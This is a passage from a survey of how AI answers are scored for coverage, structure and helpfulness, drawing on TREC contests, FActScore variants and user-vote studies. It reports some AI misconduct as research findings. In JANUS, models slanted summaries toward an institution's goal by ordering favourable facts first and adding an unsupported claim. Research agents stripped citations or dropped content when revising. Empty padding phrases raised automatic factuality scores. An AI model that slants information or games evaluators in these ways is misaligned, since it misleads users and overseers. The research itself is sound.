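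These tests show that Core lowers the scores of deliberately bad text. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare its scores with human ratings, and they warn that Core depends on the accuracy of the inference models and won't stop every trick. Core withholds credit from claims that add nothing, but it doesn't penalise omissions, so a biography consisting of one specific, correct fact would still score 100%.

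### Phrases with no factual content

Padding can raise some scores even when it contains no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic scorers that compare a summary with the document it summarises. They searched high-scoring summaries for characteristic word pairs, from which they took the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary follows from the document. Neither contains any information about the document's subject.

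Adding one of these phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 on most scorers that rely on trained models, about as much as when people corrected real errors. On four scorers, the phrases alone scored on average over 0.2 points higher than the summaries they replaced. One of the four was MiniCheck, the safest single choice in Ding and colleagues' comparison. In an example that Ramprasad and Wallace chose because the increase was large, MiniCheck's score for a statement about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

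GPT-2's obvious biographies scored well because their claims were true and the formula counts true claims, which is the problem Core addresses. The empty phrases scored well because the trained scorers' results depend partly on wording typical of accurate summaries. A better scorer can fix this second problem. The phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores when it was prompted to judge consistency directly.

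GPT-4o-mini's weakness was relying on what it already knew. When the source document contradicted common knowledge, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate. Even if a scorer made no mistakes, short and cautious answers would still have an advantage because the score would be calculated as the same ratio.

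### A subject with a complete list of facts

To measure coverage exactly, an evaluator needs a list of everything a good answer should contain, and few subjects have one. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used Formula 1 racing, where public timing data record each car's laps and tyre changes. The models received data from a race and had to explain a strategic decision, such as an "undercut", in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to get ahead of him. For an undercut, the list contains the lap on which each driver stopped, the move itself, whether it worked and how much time it gained. Software derives the list from the timing data by fixed rules.

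A language model extracts the claims from each explanation and a program checks them against the data. This gives three scores:

precision P = (supported claims) / (all claims in the explanation)

recall R = (listed facts that the explanation states correctly) / (all listed facts)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is an ordinary grounding score, and recall measures coverage. The F1 score is high only if both are high. Six models explained a test sample of 207 decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

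| Model | Precision, Portuguese | Recall, Portuguese | F1, Portuguese | F1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.790 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.598 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.805 |

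Santillana's main example is Grok-4.3 in Portuguese, which had the highest precision but the lowest F1, and stated fewer than half of the listed facts. The example is weaker than it sounds because GPT-5.5 was only 0.001 behind on precision, and five of the six F1 scores lay between 0.608 and 0.648, so small changes could reorder those five models on either measure. In English, Grok led on F1, with a recall of 0.838, but that comparison is less reliable because a content filter on the hosting platform blocked about a third of the English prompts for Grok and DeepSeek.

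The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more robust. In Portuguese, it had the lowest precision of the six models but the highest F1, by a margin of 0.18, because it made nearly twelve claims per explanation while Grok made about four. It also had the lowest precision and highest F1 in Spanish. The models differed much more in coverage than in accuracy. In Portuguese, recall varied by 0.38 across the models and precision by 0.07, so a table of grounding scores would have shown only the smaller difference.

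Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when Santillana gave five of the models an English prompt to state every fact the data supported. This tested whether the models had omitted facts because the standard prompt was to explain the decision using only the data, not to give a full account. A good short explanation might reasonably leave out the driver's finishing position.

Nearly all of that fall came from Grok, whose recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.27, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each improved by about 0.1. Without Grok, the mean hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.52. The experiment shows that asking for completeness doesn't reliably produce it, but not that asking usually backfires. A drop as large as Grok's could also reflect a scoring fault. Santillana reports that in earlier runs failed extractions silently counted as zero coverage and briefly reversed a ranking, until he rescored those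 runs.

A second test, with US weather forecasts, gave a milder and more mixed result. DeepSeek was the least precise of five models in English, Spanish and Portuguese, but it had the highest F1 in English and Spanish and the lowest in Portuguese. So lower precision doesn't always come with better coverage, and a precision score is a poor guide to coverage.

Precision and recall can both be high when the facts an answer should include are known in advance. Santillana also trained several small models on explanations that software had generated from the lists, and they reached about 0.99 precision and 0.97 recall. He notes that the models may only have learned to copy the templates.

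"Complete" also has a narrow meaning here. The list contains every fact that the software's rules can derive, which isn't everything a racing engineer would mention. The checker ignores claims of types it can't recognise. One explanation named a driver who appeared nowhere in the data and credited him with a swing in the championship, yet it got a perfect precision score. No human readers judged the explanations. The automatic score correlated at 0.55 with the verdicts of a separate model judge.

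### Counting towards a target

For most questions nobody can write down every relevant fact, so coverage has to be an estimate. Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed one in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their measure, F1@K, replaces the list with a single number, K, the number of supported facts that a reader is assumed to want. With S for the number of supported facts in the answer:

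recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K combines this with precision the way the ordinary F1 score does. An answer gains nothing from facts beyond K, and one with only one or two supported facts now scores badly.

The choice of K in F1@K is arbitrary, and it can decide which answer scores higher. Take a short answer with 10 claims, all supported, and a long answer with 40 claims, of which 32 are supported. If K is 10, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one 0.89. If K is 32, the long answer still scores 0.89, but the short one scores 0.48. A question about a date and a question about the causes of a war need very different values of K. F1@K also counts every supported fact, even if the reader doesn't need it. Answer B, with its facts about storage and manufacture, would score as high as a correct answer of the same length.

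### Lists of nuggets

Evaluators can get closer to what readers need by writing a list for each question. A nugget is one item on a list of facts that assessors decide a good answer should contain. At TREC 2025, where the questions were several sentences long and answers could have up to 400 words, Upadhyay and colleagues describe the procedure in its most manual form:

1. Several language models read the documents that assessors have judged relevant and propose nuggets. One of them, GPT-4.1, then merges the proposals and removes duplicates.
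2. The software labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential.
3. Human assessors edit the list. They rewrite unclear nuggets, split complicated ones and change the labels where they disagree.
4. The assessors read each answer and decide, for every nugget, whether the answer states it fully, partly or not at all.

The main measure is the strict vital score:

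strict vital score = (vital nuggets that the answer states fully) / (all vital nuggets)

Nuggets labelled "okay" get no credit, and neither do partial matches. For the question about the societal impact of sport, one vital nugget was that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial, and another was that events such as the Olympics foster national pride. An answer that fully stated the first and only touched on the second would get credit only for the first. The sentence that merely repeated the question wouldn't match either nugget, even though assessors had labelled it as fully supported.

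Upadhyay and colleagues publish nugget scores and citation scores in separate tables. Human assessors judged both for 20 runs, a run being one system's full set of answers. Seven of them show the range:

| Run | Strict vital score | Weighted citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| auto_plan | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| wingii-v3-gpt | 0.21 | 0.58 |
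| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

The run with the best citations had the worst coverage. Its name suggests that it assembled answers without a language model, which would make it another case of copied text with accurate citations but little useful content. The run with the best coverage averaged little more than a third of full marks for its citations.

Across all 20 runs, however, the correlation between the two scores is only about −0.1. Seven runs had very poor citation precision (below 0.2) and mediocre or worse coverage. Among the other 13, the correlation is −0.89. Systems that cite competently therefore seem to face a trade-off, but a system can easily be bad at both. The comparison is rough because the nugget scores cover 22 questions and the citation scores cover 17.

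Even the best run stated only 39% of the vital nuggets. A looser measure divides each question into parts and counts a part as covered if the answer fully states at least one of its nuggets. The same run covered 70% of the parts. Its answers usually said something about each part of the question but left out many of the essential facts.

When GPT-4.1 replaced the assessors and matched the same edited nuggets to the same answers, all 20 runs scored higher. Kun-Third rose from 0.39 to 0.48 and LAS-agentic-RAG-agent from 0.37 to 0.50. The order of the runs stayed similar, so automatic matching looks adequate for comparing systems but unreliable for measuring how much of the needed information an answer contains.

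### Supported reports with few of the needed facts

The strict vital score ignores citations, so an answer gets credit for a nugget even if its source doesn't back it up. Another TREC contest, RAGTIME, required both the nugget and a citation that supports it. Systems wrote reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, for readers such as an archaeologist preparing an expedition to Machu Picchu. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) describe nuggets written as questions with answers, about 16 for each request. A report covers a nugget only if one of its sentences gives an answer and the documents cited for that sentence fully support it.

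Assessors compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets, and 9,485 of the sentences mentioned at least one. The other 61% mentioned none. Some of those may have been useful introductions or transitions, but the reports were limited to 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, which left little room for them.

All the systems had low coverage. Lawrie and colleagues report 0.227 as the highest human-judged figure, although their results include a run with 0.232. The run with the best sentence support, the share of sentences that every cited document fully supports, scored 0.643 on that measure and 0.178 on coverage. The run with the best coverage scored 0.312 on support. One of the organisers' baselines came second on coverage and fifth on support, so it was possible to do fairly well on both.

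Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks, while coverage still needs work. Their automatic scores are consistent with this, with many runs above 0.9 for support. But the claim about citation accuracy looks optimistic given the human scores, since more than a third of the sentences lacked full support even in the best run. Human labels were missing for about a third of the citations because of an error in distributing the work, so GPT-5 Mini labelled those instead. It seems to have been strict, so the true support figures may be somewhat higher.

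RAGTIME also lets us check directly whether ranking systems by support would order them correctly for coverage. Human assessors and an automatic judge both scored the short reports, and Lawrie and colleagues compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

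| Human ranking | Automatic ranking by support | Automatic ranking by coverage |
|---|---|---|
| By support | 0.663 | −0.035 |
| By coverage | 0.436 | 0.549 |

The human ranking by support was unrelated to the automatic ranking by coverage, but the human ranking by coverage was moderately related to the automatic ranking by support. These two results seem contradictory.

This is probably because the assessors and the automatic evaluation counted coverage differently. The assessors' figure leaves out nuggets in unsupported sentences, so poor citations lower a system's coverage as well as its support. The automatic figure seems to have included those nuggets in practice. One run had an automatic support of 0.004 and an automatic coverage of 0.223, which would be almost impossible if they had been left out. The −0.035, which is effectively zero, is therefore the better estimate of how much a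 support score reveals about whether the needed facts are present.

### Incomplete lists and long answers

All these results depend on the nugget lists, which are incomplete because assessors can only write nuggets from documents they have read. When RAGTIME's assessors drafted a request, they looked at no more than 30 documents in each of two languages, from a collection of about four million. They later read documents that the competing systems had cited or retrieved, which helps, but a system still gets no credit for a correct and useful fact if it comes from a document that no assessor read.

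Two people, or a person and a model, can also write very different lists. In RAGTIME's practice round, language models turned the passages that assessors had marked into an average of 146 nugget questions per request. In the main round, assessors wrote the questions themselves and averaged 16. A short report can't cover 146 items, so its score would depend more on the list than on the report.

In the 2026 contest, the same answers scored very differently depending on whether people or software wrote the nuggets. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's seven entries, which wrote reports of up to 1,024 words. For 25 of the questions, the organisers scored every report twice, once with each kind of nugget, and used the same model for the matching both times. The median strict vital score among all the competing systems was 0.488 with the human nuggets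 and 0.155 with the automatic ones.

The change of list affected some systems more than others. One of the team's strongest entries, whose reports averaged 834 words over the whole contest, fell only from 0.691 to 0.644. The team's weakest entry, which averaged 389 words, fell from 0.460 to 0.139. The human lists had faults too, as two of the 25 contained no vital nuggets, so no system could average more than 0.92.

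Longer reports lost less, which points to another objection, that coverage can reward length. Nugget scores don't penalise irrelevant material, so answer D, with its three needed facts scattered among seventeen others, would get full coverage. Zendel and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and coverage within each topic. It averaged 0.42 in the batch of questions for which assessors had written the lists of requirements, and 0.72 in the batch with automatically generated nuggets.

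The correlation doesn't prove that length itself raises the score. Zendel and colleagues call it descriptive, because the systems that wrote longer reports also differed in other ways, and the two batches had different questions. Longer reports would also be expected to score somewhat higher, since stating more facts takes space. Even so, a developer who uses only a coverage score has no reason to cut anything, just as one who uses only a grounding score has no reason to add anything.

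One failure in the same contest shows why coverage is still worth measuring. Asked about rules on using AI in hiring, a system built on the open model GLM-5 wrote a 922-word draft. A review step then prompted it to add a citation to the opening sentence and keep the rest. The system returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted that as the finished report. If the new citation was sound, the report could have received a perfect grounding score. The report's coverage was zero, and human assessors preferred another system's report in all eight comparisons.

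But assessors didn't always prefer the report with more coverage. In the first batch of 17 questions, the GLM-5 system had a strict vital score of 0.853, while another of the team's systems, built on GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 0.892. Assessors who judged the reports as a whole still favoured the GLM-5 system on 13 questions. On a question about school safety, the GLM-5 system covered a quarter of the vital items and the GPT-5.6-Sol system covered three quarters, but the GLM-5 system won 13 of its 14 comparisons and the GPT-5.6-Sol system won 6 of 14. In the second batch, where assessors wrote nuggets before comparing the reports, they favoured the GPT-5.6-Sol system, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

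Zendel and colleagues looked for an explanation in the writing. The GLM-5 reports were easier to read on all 17 questions by a standard formula, with sentences averaging 22 words instead of 35. They were also shorter on 15 questions. Neither readability nor length predicted which questions the system won by the widest margins. Because its reports were easier to read on every question, the data can't separate the effect of readability from that of other differences, such as organisation.

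## Order and structure, which claim-by-claim scoring ignores

Structure is the order, grouping and emphasis of an answer's content. It differs from fluency, which is how well each sentence reads, and from coverage, which is whether the answer includes the needed content. Answer D has full coverage and may be fluent throughout, but it is a poor answer because the three facts the patient needs are hard to find.

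The cost to the reader is easy to estimate. If k needed facts fall at random among n claims, the last of them comes on average at position

k(n + 1) / (k + 1)

If the three facts the patient needs are placed at random among twenty claims, the last one comes, on average, at position 3 × 21 / 4 = 15.75. She would have to read about sixteen claims to find everything she asked for, and she can't know in advance when to stop. If she stops reading once she has found the dose, she may miss the sentence about warfarin.

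### Why shuffling leaves the score unchanged

A grounding score can't register any of this. *FactCorrector* (2026), which presents a method for correcting long answers, defines the score over a set of claims, and a set has no order. Let v(aᵢ) be 1 if the source supports claim aᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. Then for any reordering π of the n claims,

(1/n) × Σ v(a_π(i)) = (1/n) × Σ v(aᵢ)

because both sides add up the same verdicts. Answer D's twenty claims can stand in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and every one of them scores 1.00.

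Nugget scores ignore order too, since an assessor gives credit for a nugget wherever it appears. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for factual completeness, argues that both approaches treat an answer as a flat list of separate yes-or-no checks, which can't express ordering or grouping.

The equation is about claims, however, and an answer consists of sentences, whose meaning can depend on their neighbours. Suppose "Take it every eight hours" follows a sentence about the painkiller, and shuffling moves it to just after one about warfarin. "It" now seems to mean warfarin, so the splitting step could produce a false and dangerous claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two tools that look beyond the single sentence: SAFE, which has a separate step for resolving vague references, and VeriScore, which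 uses neighbouring sentences when it extracts claims.

Shuffling a text can therefore lower its grounding score, but only by garbling what the sentences refer to. If every sentence names its own subject, shuffling doesn't lower the score, even if it makes the needed facts harder to find.

### True facts that combine into a false account

The arrangement of claims can also make an answer false. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages, which often described more than one of these people, and had language models use the passages to write a biography with citations.

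One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's year of birth with the year of death of another Dick Hanley, from American football. The biography describes a person who never existed, but it has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each statement.

The corrected score, D-FActScore, changes which source each claim has to match:

1. Annotators, or a language model, group the claims that a reader without prior knowledge would take to be about the same person.
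2. They match each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best.
3. They check every claim in the group against that page alone.
4. They then calculate the score as in FActScore.

Three annotators applied both scores to 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
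| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama led Tulu by 2.9 points on the ordinary score but trailed it by 4.8 on the corrected one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which kept each claim supported, but it wrote about different people with the same name as if they were one person. ChatGPT mostly told them apart and wrote about each in turn.

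An automatic version of the corrected score ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it was too lenient, giving Llama 86.4% instead of 78.4%. The names were chosen to be hard, so the experiment doesn't show how often models mix people up in ordinary use.

A false order of events can mislead in the same way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in which they happened in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, she goes out with John first, which seems to provoke Mike's violence.

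FActScore separated the true summaries from the shuffled ones with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best scorer that checks one sentence at a time reached 0.57. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.64 when it compared the whole text with the source.

Zheng and colleagues then proposed DoveScore, which treats events separately from lasting facts such as "octopuses have three hearts":

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

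Here S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the same share for the lasting facts, and α is the proportion of claims that are events. S_EO measures order as 1 minus the share of event pairs that have swapped places, so a complete reversal gives 0. DoveScore reached 0.65, far above FActScore with the same model but only a point above the whole-text judge. On the most lightly shuffled stories it scored 0.58. All the judges were small or older models, and current ones would probably do better.

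The shuffled stories don't seem fully supported, because their order implies a false claim, that the outing came before the violence. If so, the fault lies in the splitting step, which discards the links between claims. Restoring the links would take many more checks, since even ten events have 45 pairwise orders, and time is only one kind of link. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. If the splitter extracted the two facts and dropped the "because", the sentence would get full marks.

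A scorer cannot simply penalise every departure from chronological order either. Zheng and colleagues also had the true summaries retold with devices such as flashbacks, and the retellings were still true.

### Favourable facts first

Emphasis is harder to treat as a hidden false claim. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios about a decision, such as whether a family should join a health insurance plan, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment.

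The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The summaries included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts without a goal and 98.5% with one. To measure order, Giannouris and colleagues took every pair of one favourable and one unfavourable fact and recorded which came first. With a goal, the favourable fact came first more often, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The shift was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 configurations, and also for 11 when the comparison included only summaries with all six facts.

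The wording changed as well. In the insurance example, a yearly maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and the lack of cover outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net". The summary also stated that the restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. A grounding score should penalise the premium claim but not the order.

Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair was goal-driven. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest. So readers notice the distortion, but the test can't show how much of it comes from order, because the distortion score averages order with wording and three other measures.

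### Rating coherence and presentation

To measure structure, assessors have to judge the text as a whole. Summarisation researchers were already doing this in the 2000s, when assessors at the Document Understanding Conferences, a US evaluation programme for automatic summaries, rated structure and coherence on a separate scale from grammar. Later studies often asked for separate ratings of coherence, fluency and factual consistency, so a summary made of accurate sentences in a confusing order could score high on consistency and low on coherence.

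Model judges now do much of this work, often with a fixed list of questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested whether five deep research agents could revise their own reports, and scored every report in three separate ways. For comprehensiveness, their term for coverage, a model judge applied criteria that experts had written for each question. For factuality, it checked claims against the web pages they cited. For presentation, it answered ten yes-or-no questions that were the same for every report. These ask, for example, whether the sections follow a logical order, whether the headings are consistent, and whether parallel items appear in lists or tables. With J(r, pⱼ) equal to 1 if report r passes question pⱼ:

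presentation = (1/10) × Σ J(r, pⱼ)

The judge skips the questions about tables and cross-references if a report has none.

The table gives results for one of the three question sets. The changes are those after a second turn, in which the agent was asked only to reflect on its report and revise it. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that the cited pages support. Tongyi's agent has no figure for it because its makers didn't train it to cite.

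| Agent | Coverage (%) | Change | Citation faithfulness (%) | Change | Presentation (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62.3 | −1.5 | 63.6 | −10.3 | 97.9 | +1.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 70.9 | −5.2 | 71.7 | −55.6 | 90.8 | +4.6 |
| LangChain | 60.9 | +3.2 | 72.5 | −4.8 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Tongyi | 58.5 | −0.3 | – | – | 99.3 | −1.2 |
| DR Tulu | 60.7 | −0.7 | 64.7 | −3.9 | 98.2 | −1.1 |

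Sonar's revised reports looked better but were much harder to verify. After the prompt to reflect, 68% of its reports across the three sets had no citations left. Losing the citations may have helped its presentation score, since part of the list concerns consistent citation format and a report without citations can't have inconsistent ones.

Agents often damaged the content when they revised the format. When a simulated user asked only for format or style changes, coverage fell for all five agents on all three sets, by between 1.0 and 16.2 points. One agent, asked to vary its sentence lengths, dropped the last paragraph of a section on a company's history.

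The presentation scores are less informative than the other two. Four of the five agents started within three points of full marks, so the list can't distinguish a decent report from an excellent one. Sonar scored 90.8%, failing about one question in ten, and Chen and colleagues report that it consistently failed the one about lists and tables. Most of its gap to the others therefore reflects its use of prose, which some readers prefer. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on coverage by hand and agreed with 95.8% of them, but the sample didn't include verdicts on presentation.

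Readability scores also vary little in *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 configurations of AI tools that prepare sales staff for customer meetings. Coverage scores ranged from 1.44 to 4.31, but readability scores only from 3.67 to 4.06. The configuration with the lowest coverage scored higher on readability than the one with the highest coverage. Either these systems organise their reports about equally well, or the ratings don't reflect the differences.

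### Comparing whole reports

Some evidence suggests that the ratings miss differences. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rewrite each of 40 research reports three times, to make it better, worse or different but equally good. Human reviewers confirmed that the rewrites had come out as planned. A model judge then had to detect the direction of each change, and 25 of its verdicts concerned readability. It got 6 of those 25 right when it scored each report by itself, fewer than random guessing among three options would average, and 21 when it compared reports in pairs.

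Comparison didn't help on evidence, where the judge that scored reports singly got 9 of 18 right and the one that compared them got 8. Wu and colleagues also used the same reports to tune the threshold for counting a difference as real, so all these figures are somewhat inflated. Still, the gap on readability is large. The reason may be that most reports seem passable when read alone, and their faults of order become noticeable only beside a better version.

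The benchmark has 1,099 criteria for 40 research tasks, and its instructions separate criteria that need fact-checking from those a judge can apply by reading the report. For criteria that depend on evidence, the judge must pick out an exact passage, and a second model then looks up its citations. The judge may not request outside checks for criteria that concern only the report, such as coverage and organisation.

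Of the 121 readability criteria, 120 involve comparing two reports. The judge compares content using a map of each report's claims, linked to the original passages, but must read both reports in full to compare organisation and expression. This fits the shuffling argument, since extracted claims no longer show how the report presented them.

To test the method against human opinion, one reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports, choosing the better report or a tie. The judge agreed with the reviewer on overall quality in 86% of pairs, but on readability in only 67.5%. With only one reviewer, we can't tell whether the judge assesses structure badly or people would disagree about it just as often. The judge was also less consistent on readability, changing its verdict in about 13% of cases when the order of the two reports was swapped, compared with 9% across all criteria.

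The published scores also bear on whether well-supported reports tend to be well organised. Across the nine systems tested, the correlation between the evidence and readability scores is about 0.90. Systems that support their claims well therefore seem to organise them well too, at least over a field that runs from the strongest agents to much weaker ones. The figure probably overstates the link, because the same model judged both qualities, and a generally better system does better at everything. The ranking is less tidy at the top. Kimi's agent was the most readable, with 74.5, but only third on evidence. LongCat's was second on evidence and scored 66.6 for readability. (Several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes LongCat.)

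### Whether structure can be scored without knowing the reader

A fixed list of questions can catch structural faults that would be faults for any reader, such as a passage that appears twice, a "see above" with nothing above it, or a table without units. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the presentation judge receives the report and the ten questions but not the user's request. Yet one question asks whether the sections "directly address the research question", which the judge would have to infer from the report.

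What should come first depends on the reader. The patient needs the sentence about warfarin at the top. A pharmacist may already know that and want the tablet strength first. Someone checking that a summary omits nothing from the leaflet might be happy with answer D, especially if it followed the leaflet's order.

Chen and colleagues used 21 sample requests to simulate feedback on format. One asks for a real-world analogy with every technical concept, and another for concise sections with the long explanations moved to an appendix. The agents carried out between 86% and 99% of such requests, but their presentation scores fell in 11 of 15 comparisons. Although the scores were already near the maximum and had little room to rise, the ten questions evidently don't measure whether a report has the form its reader asked for. Chen and colleagues also chose not to penalise length, because the ideal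 length varies with the question and the user.

Criteria written for each task, like the readability guidelines in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, reflect a particular reader's needs more closely, but they require about three extra guidelines per question. Reusing a nugget list might take less work. The software of Giannouris and colleagues already records where each supplied fact first appears in a summary. Doing the same for vital nuggets would show how many claims a reader has to get through before she has all of them. For answer D the number is about sixteen, and it could be three. This measure would still miss bad grouping, and it would depend on how well the assessors judged what she needed to know.

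## Helpfulness as judged by readers and by language models

Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the purpose of the person who asked. Researchers measure it in three ways. Perceived helpfulness is a reader's rating of an answer after reading it, like the utility scores in the 2023 search-engine audit. Preference is a choice between two answers to the same question. Task success is whether the reader then achieves what she set out to do, which for the patient on warfarin means treating her pain safely. Ratings and preferences are the easiest to collect because people only have to read, and few studies measure task success.

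Relevance, coverage and structure all contribute to helpfulness, but an answer can have all three and still not help the person who asked. Suppose a system tells the patient: "Not contraindicated with vitamin K antagonists. Posology: one tablet t.i.d. at eight-hour intervals, maximum three in 24 hours." The leaflet supports every word, and the answer gives the three facts she needs, most important first, with no padding. A pharmacist could act on it at once, but the patient may not know that warfarin is a vitamin K antagonist, in which case she can't tell whether the answer is yes or no. A nugget list wouldn't reveal this problem, because the problem depends on who is reading.

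### What readers choose and what helps them

One proposal is to ask people which answer is more helpful instead of judging each quality separately, which assumes that people can tell. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on step-by-step plans that language models wrote for solving maths and trivia questions. Each of 300 questions had two plans. Users picked the plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to solve the question with it. The 126 users made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. A statistical model combined accuracy and speed into one measure of how much each plan helped, adjusted for the skill of the users who received it.

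The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, identified the more helpful plan for 59% and 56% of them respectively. Six reward models, which developers train to predict what people prefer, scored between 51% and 60%.

These percentages probably understate how well people can judge. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so luck partly decided which one was labelled more helpful, and that pulls every predictor's accuracy towards 50%. Users also generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, a result that doesn't depend on those labels.

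Some flaws in plans appeared only when users followed them. One trivia question asked for the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. Everyone who followed the other plan, which used two smaller searches, got the answer right. On trivia, users also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, although the repetition didn't predict success. They preferred plans with fewer steps too, and these did help on trivia.

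A plan has more hidden faults than most factual answers, so readers may judge these answers better than they judged plans. But a cited page that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to is as hard to notice when reading an answer as a hidden fault is when reading a plan.

### Votes on answers with citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a large public collection of such judgments. For seven weeks in spring 2025, anyone could ask a question on its website, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and vote for one. The site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. The voters had asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted. Three experts judged a sample of 100 conversations and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time.

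To see which features went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength s and predicts votes from the difference. Adding features of the answers gives:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + Σ γⱼdⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the normalised difference between the two answers on feature j, γⱼ is that feature's coefficient, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A positive coefficient means voters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature.

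For about 800 conversations, a language model also classified each cited page as supporting the claim it was cited for, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of supporting citations would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%, and one extra unit of irrelevant citations to 56.7%. Readers seem to have rewarded citations whether or not they supported the claim.

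Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. Voters favoured long answers, which have room for more citations of every kind, so length may explain part of both coefficients. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were also nearly relevant, such as those to a page on a neighbouring topic or for a claim that went slightly beyond its source.

Experiments on trust had similar results. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, some of whom were randomly assigned to see AI search answers with reference links. The links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and invalid or invented links raised them as much as valid ones. These increases were significant for only three of the nine topics, all of which were public issues such as inflation and gun control. In a smaller experiment, *Citations and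 Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations raised trust, and that trust was lower among participants who checked them. Participants chose whether to check, so some of those who did may have been suspicious already.

### Why researchers voted differently

Scientists who voted on a similar website did distinguish good citations from bad ones. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about the scientific literature. The 102 researchers who voted in the first phase each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. When a second expert judged the same pairs of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

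| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (together with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | (included above) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Expertise is the obvious explanation, since a researcher who knows the papers can often spot a wrong citation without opening it. Li and Aral's results are compatible with this, as links raised trust more among people with less education and among those who had never worked in technology.

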